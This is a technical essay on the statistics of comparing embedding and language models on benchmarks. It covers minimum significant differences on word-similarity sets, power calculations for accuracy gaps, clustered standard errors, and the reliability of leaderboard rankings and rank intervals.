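| Test set | Pairs | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.7$ | $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | 3,000 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Rare Words | 2,034 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| WordSim-353 | 353 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| RG-65 | 65 | 20.6 | 16.0 | 9.2 |
| MC-30 | 30 | 30.6 | 23.9 | 13.8 |

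Raising the correlation between the models from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts each threshold by more than half. Rastogi and colleagues treat 0.9 as a reasonable ceiling because models more alike than this might not be meaningfully different. Before they added GloVe and word2vec vectors to their own model, its correlations with those two ranged from 0.58 to 0.95 across ten test sets, so 0.9 usually overstates the correlation, but not always.

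Rastogi and colleagues call the MRDS a liberal threshold, saying that under the stated settings a gap below it is never significant and a gap above it may or may not be. They are right about larger gaps, since models with a correlation of 0.7 need a larger gap than the 0.9 column shows. But a gap below the threshold can be significant. ADW led MSA on RG-65 by 6 points, well below the threshold of 9.2, and the correlation between the models was below 0.9. Steiger's test still found the lead significant at the 0.05 level, and it stays significant after the rough correction for Spearman correlations.

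The problem lies in how Rastogi and colleagues computed the threshold. Their formula looks for the smallest gap that would be significant at every score level between 0 and 1. Models that score near zero need the largest gap, so the formula returns the requirement for them. The word-similarity values in the table closely follow

$$\text{MRDS}\approx1.645\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n-3}}$$

which is the one-sided requirement for two models with scores near zero. Good models need less. On WordSim-353, two models that score about 0.7 and have a correlation of 0.9 need a gap of only about 2.7 points on a one-sided test, or 3.2 on a two-sided one, instead of 3.9.

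The thresholds for accuracy tests come from a different calculation, which treats the models' errors as independent. They are about 0.7 points for each half of the word2vec analogy set and 6.6 points for a synonym test with 80 questions. These thresholds apply to models that are about 90% accurate. Scores vary little at that accuracy, so less accurate models would need larger gaps on an unpaired test. A paired test could still detect smaller gaps.

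The MRDS still usefully shows that a 2-point lead on 30 or 65 pairs is weak evidence. But for comparing two particular models, it makes more sense to put their published scores and an assumed correlation between the models straight into Steiger's formula, which needs no more information than the MRDS does.

### Two published gains

Rastogi and colleagues used their threshold to criticise the retrofitting paper, arguing in a footnote that the difference it reported between competing methods on WordSim-353 could not be significant at the 0.05 level, even with a model correlation as high as 0.9. They don't identify the two scores. In the retrofitting paper's comparison with earlier work, plain word2vec vectors scored 54.7, a rival method by Yu and Dredze scored 53.7 and retrofitting scored 58.4. Retrofitting's 4.7-point lead over the rival is above the threshold of 3.9, but its 3.7-point lead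 over word2vec is below it.

Even for that smaller lead, "could not be significant" is too strong. With a correlation of 0.9 between the models, Steiger's formula gives $z=1.90$, for a p-value of 0.03 on a one-sided test and 0.06 on a two-sided one. With a correlation of 0.8, the lead isn't significant on either test. The gain on WordSim-353 was borderline at best, and the paper should have included a significance test.

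Swivel is a clearer case. Shazeer, Doherty and colleagues (2016) trained their new Swivel embeddings and word2vec on the same text and reported higher scores for Swivel on every test. Batchkarov and colleagues doubted that leads of less than 2 points on WordSim-353, SimLex-999 and MEN were significant. But the Swivel paper splits WordSim-353 into two overlapping parts, and the lead on one of them is 2.4 points. The last column below shows the results of Steiger's two-sided test on the published scores, assuming a correlation of 0.9 between the two models.

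| Test set | Pairs | word2vec | Swivel | Gap in points | MRDS | p if $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | 3,000 | 0.743 | 0.762 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.0003 |
| Rare Words | 2,034 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.07 |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | 0.397 | 0.403 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.64 |
| MTurk-287 | 287 | 0.686 | 0.720 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 0.06 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness | 252 | 0.592 | 0.616 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 0.28 |
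| WordSim-353, similarity | 203 | 0.737 | 0.748 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 0.59 |

The doubt about Swivel's lead is justified for SimLex-999, where the lead would not be significant even if the model correlation were 0.99, and for both parts of WordSim-353. But on MEN, the lead of 1.9 points is probably real. It would remain significant with a model correlation of 0.7 (p = 0.02), although the MRDS table gives 2.3 points as the minimum at that correlation. Swivel's largest lead, on MTurk-287, is weaker evidence than its smaller lead on MEN, because MEN has ten times as many pairs.

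The analogy questions support Swivel more strongly. On Google's set of 19,544 questions, Swivel got 73.9% right and word2vec got 69.2%. That gap is about ten standard errors, even without pairing the two models' answers to each question. Many of the questions share facts, so the true standard error is larger, but it would have to be about five times larger for the gap to be statistically insignificant.

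### Do papers report these tests?

In 2016, Faruqui and colleagues complained of a "consistent omission" of significance tests from comparisons of word vectors. They credited Shalaby and Zadrozny with the first systematic treatment, and recommended the MRDS for cases where only the final scores are available. (Rastogi was one of the authors.)

Some recent embedding papers report paired tests. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025) compares its new model for African languages with an existing one, mE5, using 10,000 paired redraws, and reports confidence intervals and one-sided p-values. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* tests neighbouring models query by query, and advises readers to apply a stricter threshold because it contains about 30 tests. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large language model, with the best embedding models. Gemini's overall lead over the embedding model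 Octen-8B was 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from -2.4 to 3.1 and a p-value of 0.85. The paper calls this a statistical tie, but the interval is also consistent with a lead of two points in either direction. On classification, the embedding models led by 5.6 points, with an interval from 2.4 to 9.2, which excludes zero.

Practice still varies. El Assadi and colleagues rely on separate intervals, and the paired tests differ in what they resample. *The Embedder's Dilemma* resamples whole tasks instead of single items, and the AfriE5 paper resamples languages. Unlike the query-by-query test, these tests examine whether the lead would hold up on other tasks or languages.

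Stekel resampled the 22 Brazilian Portuguese tasks to compare the ten leading models in pairs, and found no significant difference between any two of the top six. The results also show how much it matters to pair the models' scores by task. Voyage-context-4 leads voyage-3-large by 1.3 points, with a p-value that rounds to 0.00 before any correction for the number of comparisons, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B leads voyage-3-large by 1.5 points with a p-value of 0.33. The likely reason is that the two Voyage models tend to do well and badly on the same tasks, so the gap between them varies less from task to task.

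## How many test items are enough to compare two representations?

The number of test items needed depends on the size of the gap between the two models, how often they disagree, and how much risk of a wrong conclusion the researcher accepts. A few hundred texts are usually enough to detect a ten-point lead in accuracy, but 5,000 may not be enough to detect a one-point lead.

A significance test can wrongly show a difference between two equally good models, which happens 5% of the time at the usual threshold, or it can miss a real difference. Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that the test misses a difference of that size one time in five.

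### A formula for accuracy

Suppose models A and B label the same $n$ texts. Give each text the value +1 if only B gets it right, −1 if only A does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is B's lead, and its true value is $\delta$. The squares of the values are 1 for texts that exactly one model gets right and 0 for the rest, so the average square is $d$, the share of texts on which exactly one model is right. The variance is therefore $d-\delta^2$, and

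$$\text{SE(gap)}=\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}$$

A measured gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap would fall short half the time, so the power would be only 50%. In a normal distribution, 80% of the values lie above the point that is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. For 80% power, the true gap therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

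$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{d-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the models disagree on 10% of the texts and the true gap is 2 points, the fraction is (0.1 − 0.0004)/0.0004 = 249, and 7.84 × 249 is about 1,950 texts. A 1-point gap requires about 7,800 texts.

| Share of items only one model gets right | 5-point gap | 2-point gap | 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 970 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 310 | 1,950 | 7,800 |
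| 20% | 620 | 3,900 | 15,700 |
| 40% | 1,250 | 7,800 | 31,400 |

A test needs about four times as many items to detect a gap half as large, but only half as many if the models disagree half as often. In the earlier example, both pairs of models scored 70% and 75% on 200 texts, but the pair with similar errors disagreed on 10% of the texts and the other pair on 35%. The formula gives about 310 texts for the first pair and 1,090 for the second. The first pair's gap was significant with only 200 texts, but if those were the true rates, the chance of a significant result was only about 62%, so getting one doesn't prove that the test was large enough.

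Raising statistical power from 80% to 90% requires about a third more test items. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculates that tightening the significance threshold to account for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of items needed.

The hardest input to find is $d$, because papers rarely publish it. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, suggest measuring it on validation data, the labelled examples that developers use while building a model. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test, the rate of agreement between two models on the validation data had a correlation of 0.99 with their agreement on the test data. Without validation data, the models' accuracies give a rough upper estimate of $d$. If the errors of two models with accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$ were independent, the models would disagree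 on $p_A(1-p_B)+p_B(1-p_A)$ of the items, which is 40% for accuracies of 70% and 75%. Real models usually disagree less, because they tend to get the same items wrong.

Standard software can also mislead. Many power calculators assume that each model has its own test items, and users may try to correct for this by multiplying the result by $1-r$, where $r$ is the correlation between the models' item scores. Kotawala tried this with five tools, for accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3. The right answer is 1,028 items, but three of the tools gave 515 after the correction. These three tools report the number of items for one model in an unpaired comparison, which leaves out half the variance of the accuracy gap.

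### Benchmarks that were too small for their gaps

Miller gives a more general version of the formula that replaces $d-\delta^2$ with the variance of the item-by-item differences, so it also works for graded scores. It includes terms for the randomness of a language model's answers, which are zero for a fixed embedding model. In Miller's example, detecting a gap of 3 points requires 969 questions, assuming a variance of 1/9. Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000.

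That advice is sensible for a 3-point gap. For right-or-wrong scores, a variance of 1/9 means the models disagree on about 11% of the items, which is plausible for two good models. Under the same assumptions, detecting a 1-point gap would take about 8,700 items, so a test with 1,000 items can easily be too small to detect the gaps at the top of a leaderboard.

Card and colleagues had already found this problem in GLUE, a suite of English language-understanding tests. For each test, they estimated the smallest gain over the best model of May 2020 that the test could detect with 80% power. They then compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result.

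| Test | Items | Smallest detectable gain, in points | Average reported gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest tests, the typical gain was well below what the test could detect. Card and colleagues suggested expanding or retiring MRPC and SST-2. The table also shows that the detectable gain doesn't depend only on test size. SST-2 could detect a smaller gain than RTE despite having far fewer items, because the best model already got 97.2% of SST-2 right, which left few items on which strong models' answers could differ.

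Benchmarks newer than GLUE have the same problem. Kotawala compared five language models in pairs on four tests and found that 11 of the 40 score gaps were too small to be reliable with the number of items used. These 11 included all seven gaps of up to 2 points and none above 5 points. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were too small. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) examined benchmarks on which a language model grades the answers. The smallest differences they could detect ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, but the median of 60 published improvements was 0.28.

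Kotawala's counts should be interpreted cautiously because the formula treats the observed gap as the true one. The observed gap must therefore reach 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96, which is equivalent to lowering the p-value threshold from 0.05 to about 0.005. One of the 11 gaps had a p-value of 0.049, which meets the first threshold but not the second. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair of models the calculation adds nothing to the p-value. It is more useful for planning the next test than for overturning a result from the current one.

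A non-significant gap doesn't show that two models are equally good. Someone replacing an expensive embedding model with a cheaper one may need to show that the loss is smaller than some margin, which also takes a large test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates how many items are needed to show that a compressed language model is within 2 points of the original. The median was 1,855, on the favourable assumption that the two models are equally accurate.

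### Word pairs

For word-similarity tests, the number of pairs needed can be roughly estimated from the MRDS, the published significance threshold for each test set. The threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. Rastogi and colleagues put it at 1.3 points for the 3,000 pairs in MEN when the two models have a correlation of 0.9, so a threshold of 1 point would take about 3,000 × 1.3² ≈ 5,100 pairs. The same calculation gives 5,300 pairs from SimLex-999 and 5,400 from WordSim-353. If the true gap equals the threshold, the test has a 50% chance of detecting it, and raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many pairs.

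The MRDS is too strict for good models, so Steiger's formula is a useful check on these figures. For two models that score about 0.70 and correlate at 0.9 with each other, a 1-point gap becomes significant on a two-sided test at about 3,700 pairs, and the test reaches 80% power at about 7,600. The rough correction for Spearman correlations raises these numbers to 4,600 and 9,500. Reasonable round figures are therefore 5,000 pairs for significance and 10,000 for 80% power, but only for models this similar. If the models correlated at 0.7, 80% power would take more than 20,000 pairs. SimVerb-3500, the largest of the classic sets, has 3,500 pairs.

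Researchers may also use fewer pairs than a test set contains. *SWOW-8500* (Thawani, Srivastava and Singh, 2019) compared five sets of word vectors on 13 word-similarity tests, using only the 7,779 words that all five had in common. This removed 423 of the 3,000 pairs in MEN and 1,952 of the 2,034 pairs in Rare Words. Word2vec's score of 0.648 on Rare Words came from the remaining 82 pairs, and its 99% confidence interval was 0.34 wide, about eight times as wide as the interval on MEN.

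### Why significant gaps from small tests are too large

Low power also exaggerates the gaps that do reach significance. Suppose B's true lead is 1 point and the standard error of the gap is also 1 point. A measured lead is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 points, so any significant lead for B is at least nearly double the true one. The significant gaps average 2.5 points in size. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines the exaggeration ratio as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect, which is 2.5 in this example.

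The table below applies their calculation to a true gap of 2 points between two models that disagree on 10% of the items.

| Items | True gap in standard errors | Power | Average significant gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.0 | 17% | 5.0 |
| 500 | 1.4 | 29% | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 52% | 2.8 |
| 1,950 | 2.8 | 80% | 2.2 |

Card and colleagues simulated the same situation with McNemar's test. With 500 items, the power was about 25%, and the statistically significant gaps were 1.9 times the true gap. With 2,000 items, the power rose to nearly 80%, and the significant gaps were only 1.1 times the true gap.

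If researchers publish mainly statistically significant gains, the published gains from small tests will be too large on average, even if the p-values are correct. A new test planned around one of these gains will probably be too small. For example, a team that read of a 5-point gain on 250 items would conclude that about 310 items were enough, but if the true gap were 2 points, they would need 1,950. Gelman and Carlin recommend basing the assumed gap on outside information, which for embeddings could be the gains of similar methods on much larger tests.

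*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* disputes the value of exaggeration ratios for designing studies and interpreting results. It recommends testing whether an effect exceeds the smallest size that matters, instead of whether it differs from zero. This is good advice for new comparisons, since a lead of 0.1 points is rarely worth knowing about, but it requires more test items. Showing that a true 2-point lead exceeds 1 point takes about four times as many items as showing that it exceeds zero, because the difference to detect is half as large. A reader who finds a surprisingly large gain on 250 items in an old paper still has reason to suspect that it's overestimated.

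### Items that share material

The numbers so far apply to independent items, and many test sets have fewer of those than their size suggests. The 3,500 pairs in *SimVerb-3500* contain only 827 different verbs, so each verb appears about eight times on average. The last 347 pairs are random combinations of verbs already in the set. If a model has a poor vector for *snooze*, its scores for several pairs will be less accurate.

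Statisticians call the earlier correction for $m$ items per source, $1+(m-1)r$, the design effect. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size. SimVerb doesn't fit this formula exactly because each pair contains two verbs and shares a verb with about 15 other pairs. If the correlation between such pairs were 0.1, the design effect would be roughly 1 + 15 × 0.1 = 2.5, and the 3,500 pairs would be equivalent to about 1,400 independent pairs. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and the actual correlation will depend on the models.

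Adding more items from the same sources soon stops helping. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of sources divided by $r$, however large $m$ is. With Qiu's value of 0.74 for the mathematics problems, ten templates can't give more information than about 14 independent problems. Doubling the number of variants per template from 5 to 10 lowers the standard error by only about 2%.

If the researcher has the item-by-item results, clustered standard errors make the correction without a separate estimate of $r$. For a comparison of two models, let $D_i$ be the difference between their scores on item $i$ and $\bar D$ the average difference. Miller's formula is equivalent to

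$$\text{SE(gap)}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(D_i-\bar D)\Big)^2}$$

where $c$ runs over the groups of related items. The deviations are added up within each group before they are squared. If four questions about one passage all deviate by 0.5, squaring them separately would give 4 × 0.25 = 1, but squaring their sum gives 4. Deviations that point in different directions cancel out.

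Correcting for clustering can make the standard error much larger. DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For one model's score, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points with the correction and 0.44 without it. The corrected variance is about nine times as large, so the questions give only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones.

Clustered standard errors work poorly when there are few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found them unreliable on small tests, as ordinary standard errors are. Qiu tried the corresponding bootstrap, which redraws whole sources instead of single items. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten mathematics templates, and 53% with programming tasks from two code repositories. Two sources provide too little information about how much sources differ. Qiu instead estimates $r$ from other data, such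 as earlier models' results, and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On tests with few sources, this raised the coverage for a model's average accuracy to between 93% and 98%.

The choice of groups can determine whether a test has enough questions. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro as groups, the number of pairs of models next to each other in the ranking with too few questions to compare them rose from four to six. The models in fourth and fifth place were 6.6 points apart, a gap that would need only 432 independent questions, but the lead was concentrated in certain subjects. After correcting for the grouping, the comparison needed 13,621 questions, more than the test has.

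One of Qiu's experiments is a reason to be cautious about this correction. Qiu grouped a set of mathematics problems by subject and difficulty, and the design effect seemed to explain the variation in scores well. But when every draw contained the same mix of subjects and difficulties, the ordinary intervals were accurate without correction. Kotawala's larger count is appropriate for finding out which model would do better on new subjects. For new questions on the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, the original count is closer to the number needed.

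### Judging a published comparison

Suppose a paper reports that a new embedding model labels 81.0% of 1,400 test texts correctly and an older model labels 79.5% correctly, but the paper gives no item-by-item results.

1. Count the items that the researchers actually scored, and check whether they share material. If they do, use the effective sample size. Here the 1,400 texts are assumed to be independent.
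2. Estimate the disagreement. Independent errors would give 0.81 × 0.205 + 0.795 × 0.19, or about 32%. If the models are similar, 10% is a reasonable optimistic guess.
3. Calculate the standard error of the gap. It is 0.84 points at 10% disagreement and 1.5 points at 32%, so the lead of 1.5 points is either 1.8 or 1.0 standard errors. It isn't significant in either case. The 95% interval in the better case runs from −0.2 to 3.2 points, so the models could be equally good or the new one could be clearly better. If the labels come from a probe, the choice of training texts adds further uncertainty.
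4. Look for a plausible true gap outside the paper. If similar methods gained about 1 point on large tests, 1,400 texts have a power of only about 22%, even at 10% disagreement. A significant lead on this test would then have been about twice the true one on average.

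## How stable is a ranking of many models?

A ranking of ten models involves 45 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of the 33 models in the original MTEB study involves 528. Some of these comparisons are bound to be close. If ten models have true accuracies of 70%, 71% and so on up to 79%, neighbouring models differ by one point, and detecting that gap takes about 7,800 items when the two models disagree on 10% of them. Adding more models to the same range makes the gaps smaller. A test set can therefore be large enough to separate the best model from the worst but far too small to rank the models in between.

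### The best score is partly luck

Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 70% and are tested on 200 items. Each score has a standard error of 3.2 points. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top model scores about 75% and, by symmetry, the bottom model scores about 65%. The leaderboard shows a ten-point range even though the models are equally good, and the top model's expected score on new items is still 70%.

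This is the selection effect: choosing a model for its high score also selects for good luck. Models that take the same test share some of their luck, which makes the effect smaller. If $s$ is the standard error of one score and $r$ is the correlation between the models' item scores, the best of $m$ equally good models scores too high by about

$$e_m\,s\,\sqrt{1-r}$$

where $e_m$ is the average maximum of $m$ standard normal draws. It is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. In the example with ten models, the excess falls from 5.0 points to 4.0 if $r$ is 0.36, and to 1.6 if $r$ is 0.9.

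Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, illustrate the effect with programs that guess 20 coin flips. A single program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent programs does so is 18%. They also simulated 1,000 classifiers that all had a true accuracy of 90%. The best one scored 92.9% on average with 1,000 test items, 91.7% with 3,000 and 91.0% with 10,000. With 3,000 items and a correlation of 0.36, which they derived from the similarity of leading image classifiers, the best one scored 91.4%. The formula above gives the same figure.

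If the models differ in true accuracy, the excess is usually smaller, because weak models rarely win even when they are lucky. But a better model can still lose to a lucky one. In the simulation with 3,000 items and independent errors, a newcomer with a true accuracy of about 91.1% had a 10% chance of matching the average winning score of the 1,000 weaker classifiers. With ten models, one with a true accuracy of 72% and nine with 70%, the better model comes first about 23% of the time on 200 items and 66% on 2,000, again assuming independent errors.

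### Kendall's tau

Measuring the stability of a ranking requires a way to compare two rankings of the same models. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{m(m-1)/2}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and -1 for reversed ones. If one test gives the ranking A, B, C, D, E and another gives B, A, C, E, D, eight of the ten pairs are in the same order, so $\tau=(8-2)/10=0.6$. The Spearman correlation between the same two rankings is 0.8, so the two measures aren't interchangeable. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

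### The reliability of a ranking

The reliability of a ranking depends on how much the models differ compared with the noise from the choice of items:

$$R=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MI}^2/n}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between the models' true scores, and $n$ is the number of items. The model-by-item variance, $\sigma_{MI}^2$, measures how far models' scores on particular items differ from what their overall ability and the items' difficulty would predict. Difficulty alone doesn't count as noise, because a hard item lowers every model's score and leaves the order unchanged. $R$ is also the expected correlation between the models' scores on two separate sets of $n$ items.

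Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the model-by-item noise has a standard deviation of 30 points. For right-or-wrong items, this means two models disagree on about 18% of the items, which is plausible. With 100 items, $R=9/(9+900/100)=0.5$. The last two columns below also assume that the true scores and the noise are normally distributed.

| Items | Reliability | Kendall's tau between two separate item sets | Chance that two random models are in the right order |
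|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 66% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 97% |

A reliability of 0.91 sounds high, but one pair in ten is still in the wrong order.

Multiplying the number of items by $k$ changes the reliability to

$$R_k=\frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists have used since 1910 to predict how lengthening a test changes its reliability. It follows from the definition of $R$ by replacing $n$ with $kn$. Going from 100 items to 1,000 gives $10\times0.5/(1+9\times0.5)=0.91$, as in the table. To estimate reliability from a single test set, a researcher can split the items at random into two halves, score all the models on each half, correlate the two lists of scores and apply the formula with $k=2$. If the correlation is 0.6, the estimated reliability of the full set is $2\times0.6/1.6=0.75$.

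A test's reliability depends on the group of models being compared. With 1,000 items and the same noise, reliability is 0.99 for models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but 0.53 for a group of leading models with a standard deviation of 1 point. High reliability across a whole leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that the order of the top ten is reliable.

Adding items also can't remove noise from other sources. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied language models that carry out tasks through a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its answers into actions. Some models work better with one scaffold than another, which adds a term to the denominator of $R$. If $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from these model-scaffold combinations and $n_a$ is the number of scaffolds, the reliability can't exceed $\sigma_M^2/(\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a)$,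 even with infinitely many tasks.

On the nine agent benchmarks in the main analysis, adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark with 300 web tasks and two scaffolds, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold on the same benchmarks had reliabilities of at least 0.94, so the benchmarks have enough tasks for choosing a finished system. Embedding benchmarks don't use scaffolds, but a similar limit applies when researchers rank training methods by testing one trained model from each. Retraining could change the order, and adding test items would not reveal this.

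### Rankings on subsets of the items

Researchers often check stability by ranking the models again on random subsets of the items. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* for a test of specialist knowledge with 899 questions and 42 language models. The top ten's rankings on random halves of the test had an average Kendall's tau of 0.89 with their ranking on the full set, so about 2.5 of the 45 pairs changed order on average. The leading model stayed first in 94% of the halves. With 90% of the questions, tau was 0.97 and the leader always stayed first.

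These figures are hard to interpret because each subset is part of the full set. The score on a random half of the items, drawn without replacement, differs from the full score by about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the item scores and $N$ is the size of the full set. This is also the sampling error of the full-set score, so the result for halves is a reasonable guide to how far the 899-question ranking is from the true one. Two separate sets of 450 questions would differ by twice as much. Subsets with 90% of the questions vary only a third as much as halves, so their high agreement was almost guaranteed.

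Jin and colleagues advise against interpreting gaps below about 2 points, but their results suggest the threshold should be higher. The leading model was 3.25 points ahead of the second, yet it lost first place in 6% of the halves. That implies a standard error of about 2 points for the gap, so a lead would have to be about 4 points to be significant.

*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of agreement for shortened benchmarks that keep about 35% of the original items. Kendall's tau between the short and full rankings was 0.96 in both mathematics and general reasoning, and 0.85 in knowledge and understanding. The average tau between rankings from different random resamples was lower, at 0.76, 0.73 and 0.58 respectively. These lower figures are the relevant ones for judging whether another draw of items would give the same ranking.

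### Rank intervals and multiple comparisons

A rank interval is the range of ranks a model could plausibly hold. Building one requires many significance tests, which raises the chance of a false positive. If ten models are equally good and a researcher tests all 45 pairs at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one significant difference is about 63%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 45 pairs, a p-value must be below 0.05/45 = 0.0011, so a gap must exceed 3.26 standard errors instead of 1.96. Holm's correction (1979) gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

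*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes how to turn the results into an interval of possible places for each model. The best possible place is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and the worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. If three of 22 models are significantly better than a given model and eight are significantly worse, its interval runs from 4th to 14th.

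The table below applies this method to ten models with scores one point apart, assuming that every pair disagrees on 18% of the items. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections give the same intervals here.

| Items | Standard error of a gap, in points | Lead needed, in points | Interval for the top model | Interval for the fifth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0 | 9.8 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1–5 | 1–9 |
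| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1–2 | 4–6 |

With 200 items, the test can't rule out any place for any model. Even 10,000 items don't settle which model is best.

These intervals hold for all ten models at once. A less strict version corrects only for the nine comparisons that involve one model. This is enough if the reader chose that model before seeing the results, but not if the reader chose it because it came first, since it came first partly by luck.

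Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, found that bootstrap rank intervals fail when some models are equally good. These intervals seem easier to produce, since each one is the middle 95% of a model's ranks across redraws of the test set. In simulations with ties, however, they were right only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals from pairwise tests. Neuhof and Benjamini used a demanding standard, counting an interval as right only if it included every place that the tied models share. But the bootstrap still has a real weakness here, because the redraws are based on the observed scores rather than the true ones. If one of two equal models scored higher by chance in the original test, it also tends to lead in the redraws.

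A rank interval also depends on what the researcher treats as an independent item. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 results per model as independent, each model's interval contained a single rank. When they averaged the results within each subject and treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the intervals overlapped, and three models could plausibly rank fourth. The wider intervals are appropriate for drawing conclusions about new subjects, as with Kotawala's grouping of MMLU-Pro by subject.

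Models with close scores at the top of real leaderboards remain hard to rank. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, used the results of 395 language models on six benchmarks to check how much of the final order their method could establish from half the items. The table shows the share of model pairs it could order.

| Benchmark | Top 20 models | All 395 models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 86% |
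| HellaSwag | 49% | 77% |
| GSM8K | 22% | 78% |
| TruthfulQA | 17% | 55% |
| WinoGrande | 2% | 26% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0% | 48% |

MMLU and HellaSwag are by far the largest of the six. When Khosravi and Huo chose 20 models from across the MMLU leaderboard instead of the top 20, the gaps between models were larger and the share rose from 50% to 91%.

Each time people check a leaderboard while results are still coming in, they risk another false alarm. Khosravi and Huo's method also addresses this problem, with rank intervals that allow for any number of checks. In a simulation of six equally good models, ordinary rank intervals with Holm's correction contained an error in 3–4% of runs with one check, but in 30–51% with 200 checks. Their intervals contained an error in 1.6% of runs.

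### Too few items, or the wrong ones?

All these methods treat the items as a random sample. *SimVerb-3500* shows what can happen when they aren't. It scored 11 sets of word vectors on its 3,500 new verb pairs and on the 222 verb pairs in SimLex-999. Seven of the 11 were trained only on text, including SymPat, which uses patterns such as "X and Y" to find similar words.

To find out how much the difference in size mattered, the researchers also scored the models on random subsets of 222 pairs from the new set. Averages over ten subsets still varied by up to 0.05, depending on the draw. They therefore repeated the procedure ten times and averaged again. The Spearman correlations for the text-only models were:

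| Model | All 3,500 pairs | Average over random sets of 222 | The 222 SimLex pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, grammatical contexts, 8 billion words | 0.356 | 0.347 | 0.385 |
| word2vec, neighbouring words, 8 billion words | 0.348 | 0.343 | 0.307 |
| SymPat, 8 billion words | 0.328 | 0.336 | **0.544** |
| word2vec, grammatical contexts, Wikipedia | 0.313 | 0.314 | 0.390 |
| word2vec, neighbouring words, Wikipedia | 0.274 | 0.279 | 0.328 |
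| word2vec, universal grammatical labels, Wikipedia | 0.259 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| Word counts | 0.196 | 0.200 | 0.059 |

The averages over random subsets are within 0.01 of the full scores and give the same ranking, so a small test set doesn't consistently raise or lower scores. It does make individual scores vary more. By Bonett and Wright's formula, SymPat's score on a single random set of 222 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.06.

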